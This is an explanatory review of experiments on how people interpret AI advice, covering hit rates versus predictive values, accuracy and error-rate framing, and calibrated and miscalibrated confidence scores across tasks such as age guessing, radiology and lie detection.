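In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied advice that comes without a probability. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces, half of which showed people over 21. Participants estimated the probability that each person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. Their estimates were on the correct side of 50% in 62% of cases before the advice and 66% after it, well below the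 AI's accuracy of 76%.

How much participants revised their estimates depended on their first estimate. The AI gave the "over" verdict for 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. The table compares the average response with what Bayes' rule would require if the verdict were independent of the participant's own impression.

| First estimate that the person is over 21 | Average estimate after an "over" verdict | Bayes' rule |
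|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | About 53% | 69% |

People who were unsure revised their estimates too little, and people who had been almost certain of the opposite revised theirs much more than the rule requires. The large revisions may still have been sensible. First estimates were often wrong, so many people who answered 2.5% probably had less reason to be certain than their answer implied. An average of 32% could also come from some people keeping their first estimate and others abandoning it.

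Grether's model cannot produce this pattern, because it predicts the smallest changes at the extremes. It fitted the average responses worse than two models designed for advice from a source people do not understand. A single weight for "trust in the AI" would therefore describe these participants inaccurately.

### Hit rates or predictive values

If people have trouble working out what an alert means, one solution is to give them its predictive value instead of leaving them to calculate it from the hit rate.

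About half the participants in the experiment by Kovach and colleagues received a reminder with every verdict that the AI was right about 83% of the people over 21 and about 70% of those under 21. Participants who saw these hit rates revised their estimates in much the same way as those who didn't, and their final estimates were no more accurate.

The hit rates may also have been hard to interpret. With equal numbers of people over and under 21, an "over" verdict was right 73% of the time and an "under" verdict 80% of the time, even though "under" had the lower hit rate. Participants who had seen the hit rates later estimated, on average, that "over" was right 71% of the time and "under" 62%, which is the wrong order. But participants who had not seen them made the same mistake, with average estimates of 65% and 58%, so the hit rates did not necessarily cause it.

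That experiment had no group that received predictive values, but an earlier experiment on alarms did. Sixty people performed a tracking task while watching for threats with the help of an imperfect automated detector. Some learned its predictive values, some learned its overall likelihood of being correct, and others learned its hit rate and how often it correctly stayed silent. The last group relied on the detector less appropriately and scored lower than the other two. The overall likelihood would still be a poor choice of figure to give people when the target is rare, because the system in the worked example is right in 98% of all cases but in only 4.5% of its alerts.

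In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study of mock jurors, Bernstein and his colleagues showed that error rates like these can also change how people judge someone who used an AI. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people in one group and 682 in another read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. In some versions an AI had found the abnormality, and in others the AI had missed it too. Some jurors also learned one of the AI's error rates.

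When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had found, 73% of jurors held the radiologist liable, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells such software. This fell to 49% among jurors who learned that half of the AI's alerts were false. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the AI had also missed the bleed, half the jurors sided with the patient. That share fell to a third among jurors who learned that 1% of the AI's negative results were wrong.

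Each error rate is 100% minus a predictive value, and gives the share of alerts or negative results that are wrong. No jurors in the study were given hit rates, so it cannot show which kind of figure jurors understand better. It also doesn't show that the jurors who knew the error rates judged more wisely. If half of an AI's alerts are right, an alert means a 50% chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason for a radiologist to look again. An error rate of 1% among negative results is hard to assess without the base rate. If fewer than 1 patient in 100 had a bleed, a system that never gave an alert would have a lower error rate among its negative results.

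Like natural frequencies, predictive values hold for only one base rate. The age-guessing AI's "under 21" verdicts were right 80% of the time because half the people in the photographs were under 21. At a bar where only 5% of customers are under 21, the same hit rates would make that verdict right about 18% of the time. A doorman who relied on the 80% figure would turn away more than four customers aged 21 or over for every customer who was under 21.

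## How people read an AI system's stated accuracy and confidence

A stated accuracy averages over all of a system's outputs, whereas a predictive value covers only one kind, such as an alert. Suppose four cases in five are easy, and a system gets 95% of the easy cases right but only 20% of the hard ones. Its accuracy is then 80% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20%). A user who gives every output an 80% chance of being right will trust the system slightly too little on easy cases and far too much on hard ones. If there are only two possible answers, the user would do better on hard cases by choosing the opposite of the system's answer.

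A confidence score applies to a single output, so it can help users spot the hard cases. Users can take it at face value only if it is calibrated, and even a calibrated score may not help. The system in the example could give every output a score of 80% and be perfectly calibrated, but the score would add nothing to the stated accuracy. A useful score also has to be higher, on the whole, for right answers than for wrong ones.

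Most experiments on stated accuracy test framing by changing the wording and keeping the facts the same. Experiments on confidence scores usually change the numbers themselves. Responding differently to different numbers does not violate description invariance, so these experiments mainly show how much people trust a score and whether that trust helps them.

### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested the wording on 175 university students, who played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. A simulated AI recommended a diagnosis for 60 samples. It was right about 50 and wrong about all ten that had 40% dark and 60% light cells. The students then classified 25 more samples without the AI's help.

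Before starting, 64 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read no figure. The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded. The table shows how often each group misclassified the 40/60 samples and how often the students later thought the AI had been wrong.

| Group | Errors with the AI's wrong advice | Errors later, without the AI | Estimated AI error rate |
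|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% | 22% |

The students could do this task on their own. Each group made errors only 5% to 7% of the time on samples with 60% dark cells, which should be about as hard but on which the AI gave the right answer.

The statistical tests do not support the framing effect that the table seems to show. Vicente and Matute divided the 40/60 samples into three blocks of five, two with the AI and one without. The groups differed reliably only in the second block, where students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who had read no figure (p = .022). The "80% correct" group did not differ reliably from the uninformed group in that block (p = .262) or from the "20% wrong" group (p = .997).

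The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that emphasising errors reduced reliance on bad advice more than emphasising accuracy did. That doesn't follow, because one wording can differ significantly from a control group and the other not, without a significant difference between the two wordings. The experiment doesn't rule out a framing effect either. Over the whole assisted phase, the gap between the two wordings was seven percentage points, with a standard error of about six, so the true difference could be zero or as large as 18 points.

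The one reliable difference is not a framing effect, because the students who read "20% wrong" had information that the uninformed students lacked. It is also somewhat fragile. The number of errors depended partly on which colour meant disease, and when Vicente and Matute accounted for this in a separate analysis of the assisted phase, the difference among the three groups fell just short of significance (p = .068).

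All three groups overestimated the AI's error rate. The uninformed students came closest, at 22%, yet they followed its wrong advice most often. They had a fair idea of how often the AI was wrong but didn't recognise the kind of sample it always got wrong. The average of 35% in the "80% correct" group is odd, since the figure they had read implies 20%. Their estimates also varied more than the other groups', so a few may have mistakenly entered the share of correct recommendations.

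A warning without any percentage also reduced errors. In a second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, half read that AI can reduce human error, and the other half also read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The AI was now consistently wrong about the samples with 60% dark cells. People who had read the warning misclassified about 17% of these, compared with 30% for those who had not, and the gap persisted after the AI's help ended (14% against 28%). This difference was clearer than any in the first experiment (p = .005). The warning may have prompted people to check the cells themselves, which needs no calculation with error rates. In a third experiment, however, people who used the AI made more errors than people who worked alone, even with the warning.

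### Trust without a change of choice

Earlier research on whether people respond differently to an accuracy rate and the equivalent error rate is mixed. According to Vicente and Matute, a 2005 study by Lacson and colleagues found that people looking for a signal letter among other letters used an automated aid differently when they read "80% correct" rather than "20% incorrect". Kim and Song later used the Desert Survival Problem, in which people decide what would help them survive in a desert. They compared people who read "80% accuracy" and people who read "20% error rate" with people who read no figure.

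Accounts of Kim and Song's results conflict. Vicente and Matute, citing papers from 2020 and 2023, report that the two wordings had the same effect. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, cite only the 2020 paper and report that people accepted more advice after the positive wording. In both accounts, people accepted the most advice when they read no figure. They may have assumed that the system was better than 80%, in which case either figure would have disappointed them.

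Hunsicker and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Septiari and Goedono, in which people were more likely to follow a decision aid described as correct in 8 out of 10 cases than one described as incorrect in 2 out of 10. Both descriptions state the same accuracy, so the study tests framing directly, which a comparison with an uninformed group does not.

In one experiment, 468 people chose a system for an organisation to use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. One system was 75% accurate and fully transparent, another was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third was 95% accurate but gave no insight into its decisions. Half the participants read these accuracy rates, and the other half read error rates of 25%, 15% and 5%. Both versions also gave the numbers as counts out of 100.

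Moving from the most transparent system to the most accurate one cuts the error rate to a fifth but raises the accuracy rate by only about a quarter, so there was good reason to expect the two measures to affect choices differently. Hunsicker and colleagues predicted that people who read error rates would give up transparency for accuracy more often than people who read accuracy rates. They did so slightly more often, but chance could explain the difference (p = .226). The estimate was also too imprecise to exclude a modest effect. The setting mattered more, since people favoured accuracy more strongly in medicine than in the other three fields.

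The wording did affect what people thought of the system they had chosen. On five-point scales, those who read accuracy rates rated its competence 0.17 points higher, after adjusting for which system they had chosen, and their trust in it 0.18 points higher. This is attribute framing, as with the beef labelled "75% lean". The effect was small, with the wording explaining about 1% of the differences in trust between people. Participants gave these ratings before using the system, so the study doesn't show that the extra trust would lead them to follow more of its advice.

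### Distorted percentages

People may also give a percentage more or less weight than it deserves, however it is worded. In prospect theory's account of choices between gambles, people give too little weight to large probabilities and too much to small ones.

If people treated stated accuracy in the same way, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate for gains would give these weights:

| Stated accuracy | Weight in the choice |
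|---|---|
| 90% | 71% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 10% | 19% |

By itself, this curve would make a system described as "20% wrong" look slightly better than one described as "80% correct", which is the opposite of what people usually prefer. An 80% chance of a correct answer counts as 61%, while a 20% chance of a wrong answer counts as 26%, leaving 74% for a correct one.

The estimate comes from choices about money and may not hold for choices about AI systems. A decision weight measures how much a probability counts in a choice, so someone could give 80% accuracy a weight of 61% and still expect the system to be right 80% of the time. Such a curve would therefore not show that people misunderstand accuracy figures.

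### Scores that are too high or too low

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve logic puzzles with advice from an AI that gave confidence scores. Each person saw both well-calibrated and miscalibrated scores. Advice with well-calibrated scores improved their accuracy by 20% (95% confidence interval 18% to 23%). With miscalibrated scores, the improvement was only 2%, and the confidence interval included zero.

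When an AI system stated high confidence, people were more likely to accept its recommendation, even when it was wrong. Stated confidence that was too low led them to reject correct recommendations. People can make these errors even when they reason well about probability. Someone with no other information about an answer has good reason to accept it at 90% confidence and doubt it at 55%, but will make mistakes if those scores are wrong.

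Participants found the AI more useful when its scores were calibrated, but also when they were simply high. A developer who relied on users' ratings could therefore improve them by inflating the scores, although this would make the advice less helpful.

Smaller errors in confidence scores can also cause harm. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to choose which of three cities each photograph showed. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and then made a final choice. The AI was 70% accurate for all three groups of 42, but its average confidence differed between them.

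| Average confidence | Recognised that the scores were off | Adoption of the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 40% | 6.5% |
| 70% (matched) | – | 57% | 11.9% |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 70% | 7.2% |

An average error of ten points in the scores, in either direction, reduced the benefit people got from the advice by around 40%. People who saw inflated scores accepted more wrong answers, and those who saw scores that were too low rejected more right ones. Yet the three groups reported similar levels of trust in the AI, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the problem.

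Few people noticed, which is unsurprising because they weren't told whether the answers were right and could judge the AI only by what they knew about the cities. Even with feedback, a person would need to see about 80 answers before a ten-point gap was twice its standard error.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers disclosed whether the scores were too high, too low or about right, gave feedback after each practice task and summarised the AI's performance. About three-quarters of the people shown miscalibrated scores now recognised the problem. Those shown inflated scores accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones, and their final results were no better.

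The disclosure seems to have lowered people's trust in the AI as a whole. Li and colleagues found that average trust in its predictions was 4.4 among people shown inflated scores, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although the AI was still right 70% of the time. Someone who learns that scores run ten points too high can subtract ten points and keep using them. Distrusting the AI in general is a different mistake from misjudging a probability because of its wording or ignoring a base rate.

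### Learning what a score means

People may correct a score more successfully if they can learn from experience what it means. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people one-second animations of coloured dots, along with an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots and its confidence score. In each of 50 trials, participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help. Nobody told participants that the AI was right half the time.

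Some participants saw scores centred on 50%, and others saw scores shifted upwards or downwards. A fourth group saw reversed scores, so low confidence meant the AI was probably right. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| Confidence scores | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

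By the end, scores that were consistently too high or too low hardly hurt people's accuracy, but reversed scores were much harder to use. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of people in the reversed-score group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula much like Grether's:

log odds that the AI is right = b + w × log odds of its stated confidence

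Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the score. Someone who takes scores at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. At the start, b averaged about 0.6, so people treated a score of 50% as a 65% chance that the AI was right. After each trial, the model adjusts both values in proportion to how far the person's expectation was from the result.

In the group with inflated scores, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and w rose to about 2.8. Setting the left side of the formula to zero gives the score at which a person considers the AI equally likely to be right or wrong, which rose from roughly 25% at the start to 66% by the end. The best dividing line was about 73%, so people had made most of the necessary correction.

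However, this was unusually easy to learn because the scores for right and wrong answers barely overlapped. Someone who knew the best dividing line could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. Even the standard scores were not calibrated. Under the distributions the researchers used, an answer with a score of 70% was right more than 99% of the time. Participants therefore had to find a dividing line between high and low scores, which is simpler than learning, for example, that answers with a score of 80% are right 70% of the time.

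They also had only one thing to unlearn, a general expectation that confidence means accuracy. In the experiment by Esponda and colleagues, students who had the numbers learned less from outcomes. A user who has read that a system is "90% accurate" may likewise pay less attention to its mistakes. At work, feedback may also come months later or not at all.

### Calibrated scores that conflict with what people see

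People may not be able to combine an AI's score with their own information, even when the score is perfectly calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, studied this using a card game with 703 participants. A computer picked one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Each participant saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the chosen card and gave a confidence level. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their answer.

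Each AI probability applied to two equally common piles, one with more red cards than the probability implied and one with fewer. The AI was therefore right on average, and participants could use the cards they saw to work out which pile they had. In one group, the 21 cards were a fair sample. In another, the researchers biased the sample to exaggerate the difference between the piles, so the redder pile looked even redder. In a third, they biased it to understate the difference, so the redder pile looked less red than it was and the blacker pile looked redder than it was.

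In the third group, the AI's probability and the participant's own impression were hard to combine. Once a participant knew the AI's figure, seeing more red cards could be a reason to think the pile contained fewer of them, and people don't naturally reason that way. Among participants whose first guess was the worse colour, those in the other two groups ended up with the better colour more often than those in the third, by at least 15 percentage points.

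The researchers then adjusted the AI's probabilities for this group, using the confidence levels of 302 other participants who played under the same conditions, but this helped by only about two percentage points. Because the researchers made the cards misleading on purpose, the experiment cannot show how often such conflicts arise outside the laboratory. It does show that people can make poor use of a calibrated score without neglecting a base rate or being swayed by wording.

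### Confident accusations of lying

In most of these experiments, a higher score made people more willing to accept the AI's answer. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for lie detection. The 373 participants read short accounts of events such as car accidents, saw a fictitious AI's verdict on each account on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and gave their own verdict on the same scale. One group used an AI that was 54% accurate, and the other used one that was 89% accurate.

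People's answers were closer to the verdicts of the more accurate AI, as they should be, but further from verdicts given with more confidence. When the AI called a statement a lie, people's answers were on average 19 points closer to the "true" end of the scale than its verdict. When it called a statement true, their answers were only 5 points closer to the "lie" end.

Part of this pattern comes from how Loconte and colleagues measured disagreement. Someone who always answers halfway between the AI's verdict and the middle of the scale will differ from a verdict of −45 by 22.5 points and from a verdict of −5 by only 2.5, despite trusting both equally. So the growing distance doesn't prove that the AI's confidence made people trust it less. The difference between accusations and verdicts of "true" is better evidence, because the scale is symmetrical and answering halfway would affect both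 equally.

Discounting confident verdicts also made sense for one of the two groups. If the scale is read as a probability from 50% to 100% that the verdict is right, the AI's average confidence was about 75%. That is far too high for a system that is right 54% of the time, so people who knew its accuracy had good reason to give less extreme answers than the AI did. For the system with 89% accuracy, an average of 75% was too low, and people should have given more extreme answers than the AI did.

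They did not, and this made them less accurate. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfectly separating lies from truths, the accurate AI scored 0.90 by itself, while people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. With the poor AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

Overconfidence probably contributed to people's disagreement with the AI. Those who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to disagree with it more (a correlation of .34). Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people usually assume others are honest and are reluctant to accuse them, since a false accusation has bad social consequences.

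Someone who assumes that most people are honest holds a belief about a base rate, and could distrust the AI's accusations while following Bayes' rule. Suppose a participant thought that one statement in five was a lie, and that the AI was right about 89% of both lies and truths. After an accusation, the probability of a lie would be 0.178 / (0.178 + 0.088), or about 67%, well below the stated accuracy of 89%. Half the statements were in fact lies, but participants were told only that the collection contained both lies and truths. The researchers did not measure how common participants thought lies were, so the results show that people distrusted accusations, but not whether they used a base rate, neglected one or disliked calling someone a liar.
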